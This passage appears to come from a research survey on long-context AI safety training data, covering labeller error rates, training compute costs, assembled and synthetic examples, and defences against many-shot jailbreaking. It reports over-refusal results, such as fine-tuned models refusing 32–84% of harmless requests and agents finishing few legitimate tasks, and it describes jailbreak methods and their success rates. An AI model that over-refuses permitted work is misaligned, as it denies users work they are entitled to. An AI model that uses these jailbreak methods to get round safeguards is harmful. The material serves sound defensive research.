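| Three instances of GPT-4o mini | 92.0% |

GPT-4o did worse than the smaller model in its family, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better labeller. Lu and colleagues give one reason for evaluators' mistakes. An answer may repeat attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them. Such an answer is safe, but an evaluator that has not understood the document will mark it unsafe.

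An error rate of 8% means 1,360 wrong labels in a set of 17,000. The damage depends on how many unsafe answers are labelled safe and how many safe ones are labelled unsafe. Lu and colleagues' published scores for the two classes imply that the evaluator's 40 test-set errors consisted of 12 missed unsafe answers out of 250 and 28 wrongly flagged safe answers out of 250. Its unsafe recall was therefore about 95% and its false positive rate about 11%.

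Those rates are a serious problem when unsafe answers are rare, even though they look acceptable on a balanced test set. If the evaluator ran on 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 were unsafe, it would correctly flag about 950 and wrongly flag about 11,100, so roughly 12 of every 13 flagged answers would be harmless. Training a model to refuse in all the flagged cases would mostly teach it to over-refuse.

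A larger dataset would not cancel out such errors, because if a labeller consistently mistakes explanations of defences for attacks, the answering model will learn to make the same mistake. A developer could have people review every flagged answer, but reviewing 12,000 long examples would require much of the human work that the evaluator was supposed to save.

### How the cases multiply

A dataset also has to cover the situations in which a model might fail. Chen and colleagues wanted 1,500 samples, five for every combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

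Safety adds further dimensions to cover. Lu and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task. Combined with Chen and colleagues' six lengths, and with five positions for the harmful passage, these give 1,260 combinations. Five examples of each, plus a harmless counterpart for every example to guard against over-refusal, would make 12,600 examples. At an average of 84,000 tokens each, they would contain over a billion tokens. For people to read them all once would take about 55,600 hours and cost about $470,000.

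A tester would still learn little about any single combination from five examples. As calculated earlier for agents, detecting a rise in unsafe behaviour from 5% to 10% takes about 435 cases in each condition. The tester would have to pool results, for instance by comparing all cases at 8,000 tokens with all those at 256,000.

Pooling can hide failures that appear only when two factors combine. Lu and colleagues describe one case each for Claude-3.5-haiku and Llama-3.1-70B in which the model answered unsafely when the request came before the long text but safely when it came after. They suspect that a model has difficulty attending sufficiently to a request thousands of tokens back. If so, the request's position matters more as the text grows, and a tester has to vary length and position together.

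Researchers therefore usually fill such a grid with texts they assemble themselves. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of how guard models fail on long inputs, relies mainly on synthetic samples and leaves data from real interactions to future work.

Adversarial examples also become less useful over time. Zhao and colleagues found that many WildChat users tried to get around the chatbot's safety training with jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. The best known, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times and worked only 16% of the time, while a less common one worked 71% of the time. The share of toxic replies from the chatbot dropped sharply after June 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

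The same attack can also work much better against one model than another. Zheng and colleagues tested several models on 50 conversations containing jailbreak attempts, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% for Alpaca-13B.

Similarly, detectors trained on older transcripts may get worse because new underlying models may fail in new ways, according to *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting abnormal behaviour in groups of agents. Replacing an outdated example costs a few cents if it is a short request and $18 or more if someone has to read 40,900 tokens.

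### The computation for one label

Longer examples also take more compute to train on. Most of the arithmetic in a language model comes from its N parameters. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total.

Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text. In each of its L layers, the model compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. Each comparison takes about 2d operations, where d is now the width of the model, the combined length of the queries in all of a layer's attention heads. Adding up the values takes another 2d operations per earlier token. In a text of T tokens, the average token has about T/2 tokens before it, so attention takes about 4d × T/2 = 2dT operations per token in each layer, or 2LdT per token across all layers.

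Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations as reading the text did, so training costs three times as much as reading:

operations per token ≈ 3 × (2N + 2LdT) = 6N + 6LdT

Training a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes 48 billion operations per token for the parameters, whatever the length of the text. Attention adds under 1 billion per token for a text of 1,024 tokens but 103 billion for one of 131,072. The two amounts are equal at about 61,000 tokens. In total, the short example takes 5 × 10¹³ operations and the long one 2 × 10¹⁶, about 400 times as many. The long example has 128 times as many tokens, and the extra attention roughly triples the operations per token. An example of a million tokens takes about 17,000 times as many operations as the short one.

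In supervised fine-tuning, a long example and a short one each provide one safe response to learn from. Training on one long example takes about as much computation as training on 400 short ones, which could cover 400 different kinds of request. Designs that restrict attention to nearby tokens in some layers reduce the computation needed for attention, but the model still has to process every token.

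The absolute cost is small for a model of this size. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the long example in 50 seconds, which costs about 4 cents at an assumed $3 an hour. A person would need almost seven hours to read the same text, at a cost of $58. For supervised training of a small model, human labels therefore cost far more than compute.

Memory can be a harder limit than arithmetic. During training, the processors have to hold intermediate results for every token until they have calculated the adjustments. Suppose the developer stores only one vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token and layer, and recomputes everything else when needed. The short example then takes about 0.3 gigabytes and the long one about 34. The parameters, their adjustments and the optimiser's records commonly need another 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes. If each processor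 has 80 gigabytes, the developer has to split the model across several of them, and often the example as well.

Teams with less hardware cut long texts into pieces. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on WildChat using four 80-gigabyte GPUs and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and split any longer conversation into several. This is reasonable for teaching a model to chat, but in a safety example it could separate an early remark from the later request that the remark makes dangerous.

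Reinforcement learning takes even more computation, because the model has to make several attempts at each task. If an agent makes 16 attempts and each transcript reaches 131,072 tokens, the update processes 2.1 million tokens for one task. Each attempt can also take a long time. An agent that takes 200 steps of 15 seconds needs 50 minutes, and extra processors do not help much, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The developer can run the attempts in parallel, but must then either wait for the slowest to finish or train on attempts made by an outdated version of the model.

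Rare failures make the wait less productive. If the agent acts unsafely in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing an unsafe one. A grader still has to read every transcript in the other 85% of groups to establish that they contain no unsafe action to penalise.

The strongest reason to think these costs are manageable is that a developer may not need many long examples. Llama 3's long-context abilities deteriorated significantly when Meta's developers fine-tuned it only on short examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that mixing in 0.1% of synthetic long data gave the best results across short and long tests. If one example in a thousand were 131,072 tokens long and the rest 1,024, the long ones would add about 40% to the computation. Preference training on short examples alone did not harm long-context performance, provided that the earlier fine-tuning had been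 good. These results concern skills such as answering questions and summarising, and such a small share may not be enough for safety. But they suggest that long examples need not be as numerous as short ones.

### Whether cheaper models solve the problem

Models now read long transcripts far faster than people do. In *AgentPProf* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol divided 405 transcripts of coding agents into meaningful stages in 37 minutes, using up to four parallel workers and reading an average of 29,754 tokens per transcript. A person would need over 600 hours to read the same amount of ordinary prose. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the model's input of about 12 million tokens would cost $120, while a human reader paid $8.50 an hour would cost about $5,400. Giving the model an outline and selected results instead of the full transcript used 20% fewer tokens and kept the quality within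 a limit the researchers had set in advance.

Dividing a transcript into stages is easier than judging whether an agent did something unauthorised. More demanding labels can strain a small budget. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude read entire transcripts and record where each failure began, but completed only 96 before the study's budget ran out. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

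Cheap labels also need checking, at least partly by people. To estimate an error rate of about 8% to within two percentage points, a developer needs a random sample of roughly 700 examples. With three people reading each 40,900-token example, the check costs about $39,000, far less than the $900,000 or more needed to label the whole set by hand. But the developer has to repeat part of the check whenever the safety policy, the labelling model or the kind of text changes.

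Sometimes a program can supply the labels. *MAADBench* uses escape-room puzzles, in which software tracks the correct state of the game and can label each of an agent's steps automatically. A developer could do the same in a simulated office by specifying which files an agent may delete. This works where a fixed rule defines the violation, but no such rule can determine whether a reply to a suicidal user was good.

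In cases like that, the developer has to rely on a model's labels, and the labelling model may have the same weaknesses as the model being trained. Training would then reinforce their shared mistakes. A stronger labeller helps, but a developer training the strongest model available doesn't have one. That developer can still give the labeller more time, or point it to the relevant passage if the passage's location is already known.

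## Building long safety examples from shorter material

Developers build most long safety data from short requests with known safe answers. They surround each request with other text until the whole reaches the desired length, and keep the original answer. Because they placed the decisive passage themselves, they already know where it is, and nobody has to read 40,000 tokens to work out the right response, provided that the added text does not change it. Huang and colleagues assembled most of their 17,000 training examples this way.

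### Three ways to assemble an example

If the harm lies only in the request, almost any harmless text on a suitable subject can serve as the context. Five of the eight tasks in the training set are of this kind, and for most of them the researchers started from the request:

- A small language model extracts keywords from a question that already has a safe answer, and the introductions of the matching Wikipedia articles become the context.
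- A larger model chooses the chapter of a medical reference book that best fits an exam question.
- Real legal questions come with the web pages they link to, and the answer with the most likes becomes the response.
- Between 10 and 30 ordinary dialogues go in front of one that concerns safety, which makes a long conversation.

The fifth task starts from controversial political topics. GPT-4 proposed the topics and used Wikipedia articles on them to name the groups they affect. Each request, written from the viewpoint of one of those groups, asks the model to attack the topic. Another model wrote each response following a set standard, and the researchers checked it.

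For two tasks, Huang and colleagues wrote several harmful statements and safe responses by hand, then inserted the statements into contexts of six lengths, from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at positions 5% apart. A single statement can therefore produce about 120 examples, but they all concern the same harm. The second task also inserts morally good statements and asks the model to pick out only the harmful ones.

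In the one task with a wholly harmful context, each training example is a many-shot jailbreak with a good answer at the end. It consists of 10 to 200 dialogues with bad answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies, followed by a request and its preferred reply. The crime novels appear only in the test set, so no training example contains a long document that is harmful throughout.

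In most of these tasks, the safe response was already set before the context was added. The tasks can teach a model to keep the right answer when a lot of text surrounds the request, but they are less suited to teaching it to change its answer because of something in that text, as the court order in Maria's folder requires.

### What the training changed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with eight examples per step, so each model saw less than half of the training set. The maximum length was 32,000 tokens and the average example has 40,900, so they must have shortened or left out many examples.

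The test set has 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One score measures how often the model chose an answer that showed awareness of the harm, and a stricter score measures how often it chose the answer that was also safe.

| Model | Aware, before | Aware, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 72.4% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.7% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
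| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 76.3% | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.5% | 66.2% | 36.7% | 42.8% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 56.3% | 64.1% | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | 72.6% | 74.4% | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Training made all six models safer, but in different ways. When Llama-3.1-8B detected the harm, it chose the safe answer 69% of the time before training and 70% after, so nearly all of its improvement came from detecting harm more often. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose from 73% to 87%, so it mostly became better at acting on the harm it detected. Training on harmless long documents might have been enough to produce Llama-3.1-8B's kind of improvement.

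Every model also improved more on tasks it had not been trained on than on those it had. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.0 points on the new tasks and 0.5 on the familiar ones. The models may have generalised, but becoming more likely to refuse would also raise their scores on some of the new tasks, such as extracting the details of a crime from a novel, where the safe answer is a refusal. Scores on ordinary long-document tests mostly held steady or rose, so the models were not refusing indiscriminately, but those tests do not measure how often they refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

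The gains were uneven too. In Huang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on harmful passages inside harmless text, although they write that all the models improved on every type of harm.

For the two models that the researchers tracked during training, safety levelled off after about 400 steps, or 3,200 examples. At 32,000 tokens each, those examples contain at most about 100 million tokens. Under the same assumptions as the training costs above, one processor could train an 8-billion-parameter model on them in about five hours, for about $16. Paying people $8.50 an hour to read them once would cost about $46,000, and assembling examples from shorter material avoids that expense.

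### How much of the gain needed long contexts

In the version of their paper published at a security workshop in 2025, Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with general long-context training does not produce long-context safety. They tested this by training two models on equal parts of safety data and LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long-document tasks. One of the safety datasets was their own with the long contexts removed and the requests and responses unchanged. The table shows the share of safe answers on the long test.

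| Safety data, mixed with ordinary long tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| The new tasks without their contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| The new tasks with their contexts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The full training set raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.3 points, and the stripped version raised it by 7.2, or 64% as much. For Qwen2.5-7B, the stripped version produced 62% of the full gain. The two ordinary short datasets produced at most 28%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the right kinds of request and response, which a developer can write in a few hundred tokens, together with long documents unrelated to safety.

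The results still support a weaker claim, that training on long contexts improved safety by four to five points more than training on short versions of the same tasks, in both models. But this difference is small for a test of 1,000 questions. Two equally safe models could differ by about four points by chance if their errors were independent, though testing both on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Adding ordinary long tasks to the full training set also had effects of similar size, but in opposite directions. It improved Llama-3.1-8B's result by 3.9 points and worsened Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.8.

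The stripped version also had a disadvantage unrelated to length. A request to list the crimes in a text can't be answered correctly without the text, but the stripped example keeps the original response. Training on such pairs could teach a model to invent content. A control without this problem might have narrowed the gap.

On one test with short prompts, however, the long contexts accounted for most of the gain. Huang and colleagues also used a part of SALAD-Bench in which harmful requests come with added jailbreak attacks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.9 without training, 13.8 after training on the stripped version and 33.7 after training on the full one, so the long contexts accounted for 72% of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, they accounted for 74%. One possible reason is that jailbreaks often wrap a harmful request in other text, and practice with surrounding text helps a model recognise the request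 inside it.

If that explanation is right, a page of surrounding text might work nearly as well as 40,000 tokens. The experiment compares full contexts with none, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of having any context. An easy test would be to train on the same tasks with contexts of 1,000 tokens.

### Lengths beyond the training limit

The researchers also tested the models with the maximum length set to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B kept its full improvement, rising from 49.8% to 64.8% at 64,000 tokens and from 49.6% to 64.6% at 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.4 and 1.4 points, and the 1.4-point gain could easily be chance. The other four models gained between 5.6 and 8.4 points.

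These results are probably weaker evidence about very long texts than the settings suggest. The test samples average 41,900 tokens, so at most a third can reach 128,000. If the researchers shortened only the samples over 128,000 tokens, as they did with a limit of 32,000 in the main test, then most samples were much shorter than 128,000. This would explain why scores at the two settings are nearly identical. It may also explain why untrained Llama-3.1-8B did better at 64,000 tokens (48.8%) than at 32,000 (43.2%), where cutting the middle of a sample could remove the passage a question was about.

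### What multiple choice and inserted passages leave out

The researchers in this test show a model several prepared answers and record which letter it assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes an answer itself. A model may pick a safe answer over an unsafe one and still write something unsafe on its own. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 50% is less impressive than it looks.

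A model trained on inserted passages can also learn to detect a change in subject and style instead of the harm. For example, a statement about a planned crime stands out in the middle of an unrelated text. In a real folder of letters, the dangerous passage is about the same people and events as the rest. *LongGuard*, which adds harmless text to short unsafe inputs to test guard models, presents its examples as a stress test, not as training data.

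*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds long examples that keep the relevant passages in their original surrounding text. The researchers aimed to train reward models, which score answers during preference training, on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Existing reward models could not supply the labels, because they already picked the better of two answers less than half the time at about 4,000 tokens. The researchers therefore extracted the passages that mattered for a question, had a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then put the discarded passages back around them to make a long training example.

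As with the 8,000-token passages used for Llama 3, the label is wrong if the selection leaves out something decisive, such as the ruling that lifts Maria's court order. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in their safety examples by returning to simple insertion. They turned short question-and-answer pairs with safety labels into brief stories and placed each story in a long neutral passage.

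The results for safety were modest. When choosing the safer of two answers in a long context, where guessing gives 50%, Qwen3-8B improved from 25.0% to 60.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.1% to 61.4%. Two reward models that output a score instead of a written judgement got worse, falling from 64.3% to 56.4% and from 59.3% to 52.1%. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that did not receive this training, scored 73.8%. A developer who used either of the two improved models to grade long safety examples would still get about four in ten labels wrong.

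### Long reasoning from short requests

Huang and colleagues left out long outputs because such data is difficult to build. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced what they describe as the first safety training set with long reasoning. They took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmless and harmful requests with and without jailbreak tactics. DeepSeek's R1-70B, a model that reasons at length before answering, wrote five responses to each. They kept only the requests for which Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, judged all five responses safe, then chose one response at random for each, which left 40,000 examples.

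This filter needs no human readers, but it favours easy cases. It removes from the training set any request that drew an unsafe response even once in five attempts, although a model has most to learn from such requests.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models on the result. For comparison, they also trained them on the same requests with short, safe answers from GPT-3.5, and tried three ways of controlling an untrained model's reasoning. These are the shares of safe responses from R1-7B:

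| Method | StrongReject (direct harmful requests) | WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Training on long reasoning | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| Training on short answers | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Forcing the model to skip its reasoning | 99.7% | 89.2% |
| Forcing very brief reasoning | 94.2% | 64.0% |
| Forcing longer reasoning | 42.2% | 52.0% |

Training on short answers improved safety far more than training on long examples. So did having the model skip its reasoning, which required no examples. But long examples preserve the model's abilities. Training on short answers reduced R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while the score was 39.6% after training on long reasoning. A model that skips its reasoning also loses the ability that makes it useful for hard problems. A developer could turn off reasoning only for suspicious requests,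 but would then need a reliable way to identify them.

The scoring also exaggerates the differences. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together. Across the DeepSeek R1 models, 22.4% of responses to StrongReject had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. A model that skips its reasoning cannot fail this way, so part of its advantage comes from having less text to judge. Llama Guard both filtered the training examples and scored the results, which would tend to favour models trained on those examples. Its labels matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses.

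The dataset cannot replace data with long inputs, because it covers long outputs from single requests in English, and examples were truncated at 8,192 tokens during training.

### Simulated conversations

By 2026, researchers were generating whole conversations instead of adding text to single requests. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) introduces 11,270 training dialogues, each with several images. Each dialogue starts from a harmful goal in an existing collection of single requests. Several models develop the goal into a conversation, and a filtering step removes conversations that models judge to be weak. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) offers 12,934 dialogues for fine-tuning and 2,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, another model adapts its attacks to the answers of the model being trained. The reward combines the average and lowest turn scores, so one bad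 answer lowers the reward for the whole conversation.

The training in *SaFeR-Steer* raised the safety score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, from 56.2 to 87.9 on single-turn tests and from 24.7 to 64.9 on multi-turn conversations. The remaining failures tended to come in later turns. This delay helps in short chats, but a conversation that continues for weeks can still reach the turns where the model fails.

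No dialogue in *SaFeR-Steer* has more than ten turns. Ten turns at WildChat's average of about 740 tokens each come to about 7,400 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. Images would add tokens, but the conversations would still be short for current models.

Conversations generated with a simulated user stay short partly because the simulator has to read the conversation so far before writing each message, which takes more computation as the conversation grows. Over many turns, the exchange may also wander from its purpose. *TurnWise* (2026), which concerns ordinary conversations and not safety, avoids both problems. It uses GPT-4.1 to write possible user messages independently of one another, all based on a single real request. A program then stacks them into a conversation of two to eight turns that ends with that request. For safety training, this method would remove what makes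 long conversations dangerous. Questions about a neighbour's lock, working hours and quiet tools are harmful because each builds on the last, and messages written independently would rarely do so.

### Generated agent transcripts

The use of generated data is most advanced for agents. According to *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts, researchers use synthetic transcripts when real ones are too expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect at scale. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a set of more than 100,000 synthetic transcripts. Quality checks remove transcripts with missing turns, unreadable tool calls, incoherent events or behaviour that does not match the label.

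*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a later version of the process. A planner first selects where the risk comes from, how the agent might fail and what harm would follow. It also sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely and at which step the risk appears. A model then writes the full transcript, including the tools' results, and automatic checks compare it with the plan. The location of the risk is known, as it is with an inserted passage, but here the risky step can affect everything that happens afterwards.

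The researchers used this process to produce 32,787 pairs of transcripts and kept 28,705 safe transcripts in which, according to their own guard model, the agent handled the risk properly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on these and 50,000 harmless examples of tool use, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in the table below, are tests in which tool results may contain hidden instructions.

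| Measure | Untrained | Harmless examples only | With safety transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused (AgentHarm) | 28.4% | 27.8% | 75.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 77.2% | 36.1% | 42.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed (AgentDyn) | 49.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% |
| Successful attacks (AgentDyn) | 12.1% | 9.8% | 1.0% |

The safety transcripts clearly taught the model to refuse harmful tasks, and its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks barely changed. Results on the other two tests were less encouraging. On AgentDojo, the harmless examples made results worse, and the safety transcripts reversed only a little of the decline. On AgentDyn, the safety transcripts cut the share of completed tasks from 25.0% to 6.1%. An agent that finishes so few tasks gives attackers little to hijack, so their 1.0% success rate is weak evidence about its judgement.

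Generating more transcripts would take few computing resources. For reinforcement learning, *AgentDoG 1.5* replaces real software with small simulated environments, and a test that loaded 10,000 of them used less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Generating long transcripts is harder. The transcripts in ATBench, which come from the same line of work, average nine turns and 3,950 tokens, while a working agent may take hundreds of steps. Each added step is another chance for the model writing the transcript to contradict an earlier step, such as by listing a file that the agent has already deleted.

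### Short safety data in a million-token model

The scarcity is visible in current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the first open-weight model from Reflection, an American AI company. Beam has a context window of a million tokens. Safety examples made up 1.62% of its fine-tuning examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, so the average safety example was about a ninth as long as the average example overall. Most safety tasks in the later reinforcement learning had a single turn.

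Reflection makes fuller use of the conversations it has. It trains only on the last reply, so earlier turns can contain bad answers without teaching the model to repeat them. The model learns to recover from its mistakes, and nobody has to rewrite the earlier turns. During reinforcement learning, the judge also receives information that someone with only the transcript would have to find, such as the original intent behind a jailbreak or the specific action that was unsafe.

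Reflection found that judges become less reliable as the context grows, and it didn't use them for one set of long tasks. To build these tasks, a program queries a database for the correct answer, writes the relevant facts into documents, and mixes these with distracting documents. Because the answer comes from the database, a simple rule can check the model's response however long the context is.

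*Beam Model Technical Report* uses these tasks to train accuracy, not safety, but a developer could build tasks about permissions the same way. A database could record who may contact whom and when a later decision cancels an earlier one. A program could then write all three versions of Maria's folder with the correct label for each, including the version that simple insertion handles worst, in which a ruling lifts the court order.

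## Fine-tuning on small sets of long adversarial examples

A developer who expects a particular attack can train a model on examples of it, without trying to cover every kind of long text. The best-studied case is many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt contains enough examples of bad behaviour to override the model's safety training. A few thousand training examples seem to be enough to stop this at the lengths they cover. But an attacker can use the whole context window, so the value of these examples depends on whether the protection holds for prompts longer than those in training.

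### Measuring resistance

A count of harmful replies is a crude measure, because a model may reply safely every time while coming close to failure. Researchers therefore also measure how improbable the model finds a given harmful answer. They take the negative logarithm of the probability of each token in that answer and average the results. Call this average the model's resistance, R. At R = 1, a typical token of the harmful answer has a probability of about 37%. With n bad examples ahead of the request, resistance falls roughly along a power law:

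R = C × n^(−a)

*C* is the resistance after a single example, and *a* determines how fast resistance falls with more examples. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line whose height depends on *C* and whose slope is −*a*.

Suppose a model gives in once R falls to 1, which happens at n = C^(1/a) examples.

| C | a | Examples before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
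| 4 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 4 | 0 | Never fails |

Raising C only delays failure, but lowering a towards zero can prevent it if C is above 1. The difference grows with the context window. A million-token window fits about 5,900 examples of about 170 tokens each. To avoid failure across the whole window, a model with a = 0.5 would need a C of about 77, but a model with C = 4 would only need an a below 0.16.

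The change inside the model is also gradual. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how two small models represented one fixed harmful request. After one bad example, the request's representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily towards those of harmless requests as more examples were added, and by 16 examples it was fully among them.

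### Why ordinary safety training mainly delays failure

*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) studies long prompts filled with example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse these prompts "merely delayed" the harmful answers. The fine-tuned model needed more examples before it gave a harmful answer, but adding examples still raised the likelihood of one just as quickly.

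Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They treat the model as if it were weighing several hypotheses about the text it is reading. In a simplified version with two hypotheses, the assistant in the text either behaves well or behaves badly, and each bad example multiplies the odds of the second by a constant factor k:

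odds after n examples = starting odds × k^n

If each example doubles the odds of failure (k = 2), starting odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after about ten examples. Safety training that lowers the starting odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 1,000,000, delays this by only about ten examples. Lasting protection therefore requires a smaller k.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, which includes safety training. The tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from examples. In toy models they trained from scratch, small amounts of fine-tuning also mainly changed the starting probabilities, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour stopped coming back. The researchers suggest that developers may spend too little computation on fine-tuning compared with the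 original training.

### Four thousand examples on one small model

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, beyond which more data had not helped in pilot runs. Each adversarial example contained 8 to 65 exchanges in which the assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a good final reply. The source datasets already contained a good reply to every request, so nobody had to write or label anything long. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. At the training rates assumed earlier, the computation costs about $4.

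They also tested input cleaning, which removes role markers from the user's text. The attacks on cleaned input used made-up markers, as did half of the adversarial training examples. The table shows the share of appropriate replies, averaged over two model judges, at the largest number of bad examples tested (28 for the third set of questions and 48 for the others).

| Test set | No defence | Cleaned input | Fine-tuning | Both |
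|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 (source used in training) | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 (new source) | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions 3 (new source) | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults (source used in training) | 4% | 37% | 98% | 98% |

Fine-tuning worked about as well on the new sources as on those used in training. Cleaning the input worked equally well on harmful questions and needed no training data, but it usually failed on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning succeeded partly because the small model couldn't make sense of unfamiliar markers. A more capable model might read them easily. Developers also can't enforce cleaning once people can download the weights and run the model themselves.

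The slopes show whether the defences changed *a* or only *C*. The next table gives the change in log *R* each time the number of bad examples doubles. A negative number means resistance is falling.

| Test set | Cleaned input | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
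| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's resistance held steady or rose as bad examples accumulated. Adding fine-tuning to cleaned input changed the starting level of resistance only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the slope, meaning how resistance changed with more bad examples. This is the opposite of the 2024 pattern. Combining both defences gave the highest final resistance on three sets and tied with fine-tuning alone on the other, but the replies were already so good that the extra resistance made little visible difference.

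Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the contrast with the earlier work to the made-up markers in their training set. They found that without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training data. A plausible reason is that a model trained only on standard markers can learn to guard against just that format, whereas training on varied markers pushes it to recognise the pattern of behaviour.

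The researchers also tried adding signals to the model's internal activations to help it tell the user's text from its own, but this either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal processing as well. Training the model to predict the bad replies as well as the good final one flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they rejected this method because the model might learn the bad behaviour.

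### Effects on harmless requests and ordinary ability

A model can resist any attack by refusing everything, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked how the training affected ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look dangerous than it had before training, and at least as many of 200 harmful ones. It was still as good at learning a new task from up to 64 examples in the prompt, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell slightly from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10.

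When two model judges compared replies to long harmless conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Judged one at a time, the two models' replies did not differ significantly in appropriateness, so fine-tuning seems to have changed style rather than safety. Fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations might prevent this change.

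Harmless examples in the training mix probably matter a great deal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial examples alone cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2–3%. But it also raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 32–36% for plain harmless requests, and from about 21% to 74–84% for harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

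Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested MUSE, which trains models on multi-turn safety conversations. MUSE cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 25.0%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another. MTSA, a related method, cut the attack success rate to 28.0%. Both methods also slightly lowered the model's scores on two tests of ordinary long-document work. Chen and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own defence, which adds one safe demonstration to the prompt, so they had little reason to optimise either one.

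None of this work tests whether models refuse legitimate requests that contain long runs of harmful material. For example, a content moderator might paste in 200 abusive posts with the correct decision on each, then ask the model to classify one more. A model trained to refuse after long runs of harmful material might refuse this request too. The over-refusal tests use short requests, and the learning test uses strings of ones and zeros, so neither would reveal the problem.

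### Beyond the lengths in training

Ackerman and Panickssery trained on examples with up to 65 bad exchanges but tested only up to 48, so they did not test the fine-tuned model at any length it had not been trained on. They limited prompts to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context window, but Llama-3.1-8B accepts 128,000.

They project results for greater lengths from the first set of harmful questions, the only one where the fine-tuned model's resistance was still falling. They estimate that failures begin at around R = 1, which the model would reach at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, if the slope held. They describe this as four times the length of the model's window, but it is actually a quarter of the window.

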